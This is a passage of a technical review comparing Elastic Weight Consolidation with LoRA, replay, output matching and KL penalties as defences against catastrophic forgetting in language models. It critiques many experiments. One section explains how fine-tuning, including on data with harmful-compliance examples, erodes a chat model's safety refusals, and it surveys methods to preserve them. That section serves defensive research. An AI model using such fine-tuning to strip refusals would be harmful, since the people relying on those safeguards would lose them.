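EWC removed about 8% of the forgetting, compared with 6% for the unweighted penalty and 5% for replay. The gap of 0.012 between EWC and the unweighted penalty is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.014 if the runs were independent, so the Fisher values made no measurable difference here. EWC's lead over replay is only slightly larger than its standard error.

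This version of EWC was seriously handicapped, however, because Lin and Sun estimated the Fisher from only 32 texts and took those texts from the new task, TruthfulQA. The importance values therefore reflected what the model needs to answer TruthfulQA questions, which may differ from what it needs for the other benchmarks.

They also computed separate importance values for the entries of A and B before training began. A Fisher pass at that point normally gives every entry of A an importance of zero, so the penalty would not have constrained A at all. EWC clearly beat a uniform penalty in Zheng and colleagues' image tests, which avoided both problems.

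The replay result has a similar problem. Lin and Sun replayed the same 32 TruthfulQA texts, so the replay included no old data. Replaying general text might have worked much better.

Their own method also used those 32 texts, but removed 17% of the forgetting. It gives each text to the original and the current model and compares the features, the vectors that each model passes to its output layer. With Z₀ and Z_t for the two sets of features, the similarity is

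Ω = (sum of the products of matching entries in Z₀ and Z_t) / (‖Z₀‖ ‖Z_t‖),

where ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is λ(1 − Ω). Since LoRA leaves the output layer frozen in this experiment, identical features would produce identical predictions. The method is therefore a close relative of output matching, although Lin and Sun did not test ordinary output matching.

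The feature penalty's advantage did not extend to the other experiments. When Llama was fine-tuned on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, forgetting was 0.179 with plain LoRA and 0.195 with the feature penalty. On Qwen3-8B, neither the feature penalty nor replay made a clear difference. Only the experiment with Llama and TruthfulQA compared EWC with the other methods.

Training only the top half of the layers halved forgetting. Lin and Sun attribute this to the model learning the new task less well, since its loss was 0.924 compared with 0.872 for the feature penalty. But plain LoRA's loss was 0.950, so restricting LoRA to the top layers improved both new-task loss and forgetting. Compared with EWC, its new-task loss was 0.019 higher and its forgetting was 0.347 lower. Many users would accept that tradeoff, and the method requires no Fisher values.

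Plain LoRA's high loss on the new task probably comes from overfitting. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so 300 steps of 16 examples make about six passes over them if each question supplies one example. All the other methods may have helped with the new task partly by limiting this overfitting.

The measured forgetting may also overstate how much knowledge the model lost. In the one run that Lin and Sun break down by benchmark, 93% of plain LoRA's forgetting came from SQuAD and TriviaQA, where the correct answers are usually a few words long. The loss on TriviaQA answers rose by 2.58, which multiplies their perplexity by about 13, while the loss on ARC changed by only 0.03. Answers in TruthfulQA tend to be full sentences, so the model may have changed how it phrases answers more than what it knows.

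### When gentler training does the work

Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, compared EWC with three simpler penalties on a model that finds "skills" for AI agents, which are written procedures for particular jobs. The model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, has about 600 million weights and searches by turning texts into vectors and comparing them. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, mostly on tasks written by other language models, and then tested whether it could still find skills for real tasks.

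The scores below are recall at 10, the average share of the correct skills that appeared among the first ten results from a catalogue of 34,396. The figures for gentle LoRA without a penalty are averages of three runs.

| Training | 21 real tasks | 10 other real tasks | 2,414 synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.850 | 0.534 |
| Aggressive LoRA, no penalty | 0.507 | 0.650 | 0.577 |
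| Gentle LoRA, no penalty | 0.539 | 0.850 | 0.609 |
| Gentle LoRA, EWC | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.607 |
| Gentle LoRA, unweighted penalty | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.608 |
| Gentle LoRA, output matching | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.608 |
| Gentle LoRA, penalty on changed vectors | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.608 |

Murtaza and colleagues conclude that the penalties prevented forgetting and improved performance on the synthetic tasks. But the gentle runs also used a rank of 8 instead of the aggressive run's 16, trained only the attention matrices, and had a quarter of the learning rate. The model did just as well with those settings and no penalty. Murtaza and colleagues also found in their sweep of settings that the rank mattered much more than the strength of the penalty on changed vectors.

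The four penalties also changed recall on the same three of the 21 real tasks, and by exactly the same amounts. The four models' rankings must therefore have been nearly identical.

The tie may have occurred because the weight penalties were too weak. Murtaza and colleagues divide the EWC and unweighted penalties by the number of trainable weights, so the unweighted penalty is the average squared movement of the weights. If every weight moved by 0.001, this penalty would add only one millionth of λ to the loss. Unless λ was very large, neither penalty would have had a noticeable effect. If so, the tie is weak evidence about whether the Fisher information helps, because the experiment could hardly have detected a difference.

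The same pattern appeared on six public search datasets unrelated to skills. Average recall was 0.591 for the original model, 0.590 with each of EWC, the unweighted penalty and output matching, and 0.550 with aggressive LoRA. Murtaza and colleagues do not report results on these datasets for a gentle run without a penalty, but the earlier results suggest it would have scored about the same.

### A hundred tasks in a row

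A long sequence of tasks puts much more strain on the penalty than a single round of fine-tuning. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* tests online EWC in such a sequence, using Qwen3-4B-Base and LoRA. The model learned 100 sets of questions and answers, one set after another, without access to earlier sets. One version of the test used random codes, another used facts about invented people and places, and a third used real questions that the model had failed to answer in five attempts. The scores are the share of all the answers that the model could still give at the end, averaged over three runs:

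| Method | Random codes | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Online EWC | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Output matching | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Best combination with fixed storage | 23.2% | 41.8% | 54.8% |

EWC did worse than replay on all three datasets, as it had in Tan and colleagues' test on TRACE. It did better than output matching on the invented facts but worse on the other two datasets. The experiment did not include an unweighted penalty for comparison, so it cannot show whether the importance values helped.

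Replay took considerably more computation than EWC. Before each new set, the model generated 300 texts, each from a single starting token, to stand in for the old data. Training then paired every batch of new examples with a batch of generated text, on which the model learned to match its earlier predictions. This form of replay therefore includes output matching, and it at least roughly doubles the work of training. EWC needed only one Fisher pass over the 50 or 100 examples in each set, after ten training passes over the same examples.

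EWC also interfered with learning. Immediately after training on each set of random codes, the model answered an average of 86.0% of the questions correctly with EWC and 97.4% with plain LoRA. The figures for invented facts were 89.2% and 96.0%. On the random codes, EWC's result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points.

The paper's explanation for the random codes is that the program merged each adapter into the model and started a new one, but kept the old importance values and anchors. Each stored value then applied to whichever entry of the new A or B had the same position. The anchors for the new A and B would be the final values of the old A and B, whose product the model already contained. Besides failing to protect what the model had learned, the penalty would therefore pull the new adapter towards adding the same change a second time.

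The descriptions of the runs are not entirely consistent, since merged adapters appear elsewhere as a separate option. If the EWC run did merge its adapters, its low scores reflect this mismatch more than EWC itself. Applying the penalty to the product BA, as both methods called EWC-LoRA do, avoids the mismatch. The run also used λ = 1,000 without a search for a better value.

An importance-based penalty was more useful in combination with other methods. The main experiment tested every combination of Synaptic Intelligence (the penalty), output matching, replay and merging. Averaged over all settings of the other three, adding Synaptic Intelligence raised the final score by 0.3 points on random codes, 5.8 on invented facts and 6.3 on real facts. Replay raised it by 9.5, 18.5 and 19.3 points, respectively. The penalty can therefore add something that replay doesn't, but there was again no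 unweighted penalty for comparison, so it is unclear whether the importance values were responsible.

These methods did not preserve what the model knew before it trained on the first set. The original model averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. A model trained with Synaptic Intelligence, replay and merged adapters scored 13.0% after the invented facts and 13.4% after the real facts. The penalty's failure is unsurprising because its importance values started at zero, as they do in Zheng and colleagues' EWC-LoRA. Online EWC would also have left that earlier knowledge unprotected here.

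### Keeping a model's refusals

There is less evidence on using EWC to preserve safety training. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if the new data are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting. It considers a company that trains a model to be safe and then lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. Its version of EWC penalizes changes from the safe model's weights.

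They tested EWC and five other continual-learning methods on LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The customers' tasks were school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and programming. In some runs the customer's data were harmless, and in others they included examples of the model complying with harmful requests. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with.

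The continual-learning methods consistently had lower attack success rates than plain fine-tuning. The best was Dark Experience Replay, which stores a sample of harmful requests along with the safe model's logits for them. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the squared difference between those logits and the current model's.

This method has an advantage over EWC in this setting, because a company that did the safety training already has the data to replay. EWC would be more attractive to someone who downloads a chat model without its safety data, though they would still need some harmful requests to estimate F. None of the six methods uses an unweighted penalty, so the comparison cannot show whether the Fisher values help preserve refusals.

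Harmful examples in the new data are a harder test of EWC than ordinary forgetting. The method relies on there being weights near the old ones that suit both tasks. If the new data train the model to comply with requests that the old data trained it to refuse, no weights can fit both, and λ only determines which dataset the model follows more closely.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) splits a LoRA update into a part that affects safety and a part that serves the new task. It applies a penalty based on the empirical Fisher only to the safety part, and a second penalty keeps the task part from growing too large. Tests that remove each component of the method in turn are needed to show whether the Fisher penalty itself helps.

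The paper justifies its penalty by describing refusals as lying in "fragile, low-curvature regions" of the weights, but the penalty is strongest where the Fisher information, and hence the curvature, is high. If refusals did depend on directions with low Fisher values, the penalty would protect them least.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses Fisher information only to measure how fragile refusals are. It estimates empirical Fisher values for blocks of the model, using harmful requests paired with refusals. In its analysis, the damage from harmless fine-tuning depends on how sharply refusals change along the most sensitive directions and how far training moves the weights along them. A Fisher penalty would limit that movement, but these measurements do not show how well it would preserve refusals.

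## Why might protecting individual weights fail in a large model?

Many of EWC's poor results come from implementation mistakes, such as computing Fisher values from the wrong text or not tuning λ. But some researchers think that even a well-implemented penalty on individual weights can't protect what a language model has learned.

### Does the penalty only delay forgetting?

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They conclude that penalties such as EWC slow the loss of old facts during continued pretraining but do not change where training ends up.

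The analysis uses a simplified, single-layer version of the transformer, the standard design for language models. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "university" and the university's name. The subject and relation take up several tokens, and the model has to predict the object, which is one token. The model contains two tables of numbers. In the first, the entry y_(o,s) is how strongly token s, such as the first name "John", supports object o. The second sets how much attention each token gets. An object's score is the sum of the tokens' support for it, weighted by attention.

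Wang and colleagues simplify the mathematics by assuming plain gradient descent instead of Adam. They also assume that the supports learn much faster than the attention, which they treat as fixed, and use a first-order approximation for the step that turns scores into probabilities. Under these assumptions, the supports approach values that depend only on how often tokens and objects occur together in the training data, and then fluctuate around them. If the data contain only new facts, the starting weights stop mattering and the old facts disappear. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that mixes an old distribution with a new one, in which supervised training on new data alone drives the old distribution's share to zero.

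EWC adds a term to the solution that pulls each support towards its old value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that λ then controls the trade-off between old and new knowledge. But they argue that the smallest importance value among a token's supports limits this term, so the model can keep what it knows about "John" only if every support from "John" is important. They consider that impossible in a model that stores so many facts, and conclude that the penalty affects only the speed of training.

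This last step is doubtful. The smallest importance value describes the least protected support, and EWC deliberately lets such supports move because the old predictions hardly depend on them. The penalty also changes the end point for any weight whose importance is above zero. Take the earlier model with one weight at θ = 4, which gives the old answer a probability p of 98%, and train it on data that contain only the other answer. Training settles where the two gradients balance:

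p(θ) = λF(4 − θ), with F = 0.018.

| λ | Final probability of the old answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 97% |

The old answer survives at any λ above zero, though at the expense of the new one, since a single weight decides between them.

The example suggests a better reason for pessimism. F is small here because the model gave nearly all the probability to one output, so a λ that suits other weights may barely protect this one. A model that has memorized a fact thoroughly also predicts it with high probability, which lowers the Fisher values of the weights involved. EWC may therefore give the least protection to the facts that the model has memorized most thoroughly. Wang and colleagues do not make this argument, but it might help explain their results.

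Two small models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, were trained on invented biographies of 100,000 people until they got the first token of an answer right about 95% of the time. They were then trained on biographies of another 20,000 people, with and without EWC. The table shows first-token accuracy on the old facts and whole-answer accuracy on the new ones.

| λ | Pythia, old facts | Pythia, new facts | Qwen, old facts | Qwen, new facts |
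|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.13% | 68.52% | 25.15% | 65.21% |
| 1 million | 9.01% | 39.52% | 23.20% | 39.67% |
| 10 million | 9.10% | 9.66% | 12.63% | 18.59% |
| 100 million | 8.69% | 11.79% | 13.24% | 10.04% |

By these measures, EWC preserved nothing and made the new facts harder to learn. This is odd because a penalty that held all the weights in place would have kept the old facts and blocked the new ones. Even at the highest λ, the models lost the old facts and got the first token of the new answers right more than 93% of the time, so many weights must still have been free to move. This could happen if a few weights had large Fisher values and the rest had values near zero. In Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's BERT model, most of the nonzero values were below 10⁻¹⁰.

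The theory describes where training settles if it continues long enough, so it does not rule out a benefit in a short run. Wang and colleagues found that EWC slowed forgetting early in training, and a user could stop before the old facts were gone. But their experiment was also fairly short, with at most 8,000 steps of 48 biographies, or fewer than four passes through the new data. Training stopped early once first-token accuracy on the new facts passed a threshold (the paper gives both 90% and 95%), and by the end the penalty had saved none of the old facts. For short fine-tuning, the experiment is therefore a more serious objection to EWC than the theory, although it covers only invented biographies, two small models and three values of λ.

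Replay did far better. In the theory, it moves the end point directly because the old facts are in the data again. When a tenth of the training text came from real biographies, including one for every person in the original set, Qwen kept a first-token accuracy of 94% on the old facts. Text that the models generated themselves was less effective at the same proportion, with accuracy of 63% to 65% for Qwen and only 11% to 22% for Pythia, depending on how they generated it.

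Another of their results shows that constraining weights can help preserve facts when combined with replay. In a run that also used replay, freezing Pythia's first six layers, which amounts to an infinitely strong penalty on changing them, raised the best of those Pythia scores from 22.0% to 44.8%. The model learned the new facts almost as well as before. The run doesn't show that freezing works without replay.

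### Do the important weights stay important?

Chen and colleagues give three reasons why few people fine-tune language models with penalties alone. First, estimating importance takes computation proportional to the number of weights, which they call prohibitive at billions of weights. Second, LoRA trains so few weights that it already provides much of the protection. Third, and most fundamentally, a penalty assumes the important weights are stable across tasks. They doubt this for large language models because many different weight settings can give equally good results.

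The objection about computation is weak, because training also takes work in proportion to the number of weights, and a Fisher pass over 1,000 texts takes minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. The point about LoRA is partly right. In Xiang and colleagues' GPT-Neo experiment, LoRA accounted for most of the difference between ordinary EWC and EWC-LoRA, but the EWC penalty still removed 70% of the remaining forgetting.

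The more interesting objection is that a weight's importance depends on the values of the weights around it, so it can change during training. EWC works best when different tasks depend on different weights, but the importance values it measures at the anchor have to remain roughly accurate as the weights move. Suppose, as in the earlier LoRA example, that a model uses only the product of two weights, a and b, so the Fisher value is b² for a and a² for b. At a = b = 1, the two weights are equally important. At a = 2 and b = 0.5, the model behaves identically because the product is the same, but b is now 16 times as important as a. A large network has many such equivalent settings.

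Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that EWC benefits from a network having many good weight settings, because a good solution for the new task is then more likely to exist near the old weights. While the penalty keeps the model close to those weights, the old importance values should remain usable. Instability in these values should therefore matter most when the penalty is weak, or when one set of values is used for a long sequence of tasks. The penalty also reduces plasticity, because it discourages moves to distant settings that would have preserved the old behaviour just as well.

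There is little direct evidence either way. Chen and colleagues support their claim with reasoning alone. Ritter and colleagues found that recomputing old Fisher values at the latest weights made no significant difference, but their network was tiny and learned only shuffled digits. Chen and colleagues still recommend using penalties inside added modules, for example to keep each new LoRA adapter orthogonal to earlier ones.

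### Forgetting in the output layer

EWC spreads its protection over the whole network, which may be wasteful if most of the forgetting comes from one part of it. *A Deafening Silence* traced much of it to the output layer by training models on Korean text and freezing one group of weights at a time. In five models with between 0.4 and 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing weights with equally small gradients elsewhere in the network removed less than 3%. Few weights outside the embeddings have such small gradients, so the paper also tested freezing as many weights there as in the output layer, which removed between 0.4% and 12.3%.

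The affected weights belong to tokens that rarely appear in the Korean text, and raising Adam's ε for the output layer largely stops them from drifting. The experiments did not include EWC, and the stated reason was that estimating the Fisher information requires the original data. However, a sample of similar text would be enough, and the Fisher formula shows roughly how much importance EWC would give these weights.

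Let h be the vector that the model passes to the output layer. The score of token t is the dot product of h with that token's row of weights. If y is the next token, the derivative of log p_y with respect to entry j of the row is (1 − p_t)h_j when t is y, and −p_t h_j otherwise. Averaging the square over the model's own predictions gives

F_(t,j) = E[ p_t(1 − p_t) h_j² ].

Suppose the model gives an English word a probability of 0.5 at one position in every 1,000 of English text and almost zero elsewhere. In Korean text, it gives the word a probability of one in a million at every position, and the word never appears. If h_j² averages 1 in both cases, the importance values are:

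| How one measures importance | Value |
|---|---|
| Fisher from English text | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fisher from Korean text | 10⁻⁶ |
| Adam's squared gradients on Korean text | 10⁻¹² |

A Fisher pass over suitable old text would therefore give the English word's row 250 times as much importance as a pass over the new text. Importance values taken from Adam during training on Korean would leave the row almost unprotected, so the choice of text matters especially for the output layer. A narrow English benchmark would also miss any word that its questions and answers never need.

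Even with good text, the protection would be uneven. Since p_t(1 − p_t) can't exceed p_t, a row's importance is limited by the average probability the model assigns to its token. A technical term that makes up one in a million tokens would get about a thousandth of the protection of a word that makes up one in a thousand. The layers below the output affect predictions for every token, so their weights would probably have higher Fisher values. A λ large enough to protect the rare rows might therefore also restrict the weights that need to change for the model to learn Korean.

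These are deductions from the formula, and an experiment could prove them wrong. The closest test in *A Deafening Silence* used an unweighted penalty on Qwen2.5-0.5B. At its strongest, the penalty removed 64.3% of the forgetting but also 15.4% of the learning. Raising ε removed 69.5% of the forgetting with no loss of learning. EWC should do better than the unweighted penalty if its importance values distinguish the output rows from the weights involved in learning Korean. It would have to do much better to match the change in ε.

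The output layer matters less when the new data use familiar vocabulary. Raising ε reduced forgetting by only 6% to 15% after training on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, compared with 30% to 43% on a Korean counterpart. On Alpaca, freezing the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each position separately, reduced forgetting by 28% to 45% but also hindered learning somewhat. So in ordinary English fine-tuning, most of the forgetting occurs in weights that the new task also needs, and ranking those weights could still be useful.

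An ordinary LoRA run avoids the problem by leaving the output layer frozen, but someone teaching a model a new language might train that layer too. When the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained, the loss on old text rose by 2.82 instead of 0.12. Raising ε for that layer removed 91% of that increase.

### Is it better to constrain the outputs?

EWC limits changes in the weights to limit changes in the model's predictions. If the weights are a poor guide to the predictions, measuring the predictions directly may be better.

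In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two approaches as predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. They varied the training method and settings, and measured how much accuracy each version lost on clothing. They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each candidate measure and calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve explains.

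| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted distance between the weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Fisher weighting did no better than the spectral norm, which uses no data and measures the most that a change in a weight matrix can stretch any input. The output measures did better, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed them on the new task and the Fisher values came from inputs for the old one. These results are consistent with the derivation of EWC from the KL divergence, because that derivation holds only for small changes in the weights. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, likewise found that a forecast based on the diagonal Fisher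 could be wrong by a factor of 383.

On language models with 3 billion weights, the KL divergence had an R² of 0.71. The published comparison with Fisher-weighted distance covers only the digit network, so it does not show which predicts better for language models.

The best evidence for Fisher weighting on larger models comes from *MixSD* (2026), which measured forgetting after teaching new facts and arithmetic rules to Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Forgetting correlated far more strongly with a Fisher-weighted measure of the weight change than with the plain size of the change. The Fisher values therefore contain information about which changes cause damage in models large enough that people would want to use EWC on them. But the experiments differ too much from those of Shenfeld and colleagues to show whether Fisher weighting or KL divergence predicts forgetting better.

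Later tests on language models found a less consistent link between KL divergence and forgetting:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six training methods.
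- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link when it trained models by random changes to their weights, but none when it used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.
- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on school mathematics. Their scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew.

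Researchers may disagree partly because they measure the divergence on different text. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence on an old task limits how far the average score on that task can fall, provided the scores are bounded. A penalty on divergence measured on the new task's text can prevent forgetting only if that text is similar enough to the old task's text. For example, two models could make nearly the same predictions on Korean news but different ones on English arithmetic.

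The choice of text matters even more when the divergence is used as a penalty. *A Deafening Silence* penalized divergence from the old model on Korean text while training on Korean, which removed 96% of the forgetting but at least 95% of the learning. One would expect this, since the penalty pushes the model to keep its old, poor predictions of Korean text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) applied the penalty to replayed pretraining data instead. This prevented forgetting better than ordinary training on the same replayed text, perhaps because the old model's probabilities carry more information than a single correct token. The paper also shows that a model's limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, which no penalty on weights or outputs can avoid.

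*MixSD* changes the training text instead of adding a penalty. The original model writes the answers, and each token comes from either a version given the new fact or one without it. The text therefore stays close to what the model would have written on its own. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of invented facts lowered the average score on five general tests from 72.2% to 46.1%. With an equal mix of the two versions, the average was 72.4% and the model still recalled 97% of the new facts.

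Output matching needs old text throughout training, whereas EWC needs it only for the Fisher pass. In full fine-tuning, each token of old text takes about eight operations per weight, six for training and two for running the old model. If one text in ten is old, this adds about 15% to the arithmetic of training on the other nine. With 7 billion weights, the old model takes up 14 GB, the same as EWC's anchors, but output matching does not need the 28 GB of Fisher values. With LoRA, it doesn't need a second copy of the model either, because switching off the adapter restores the old one.
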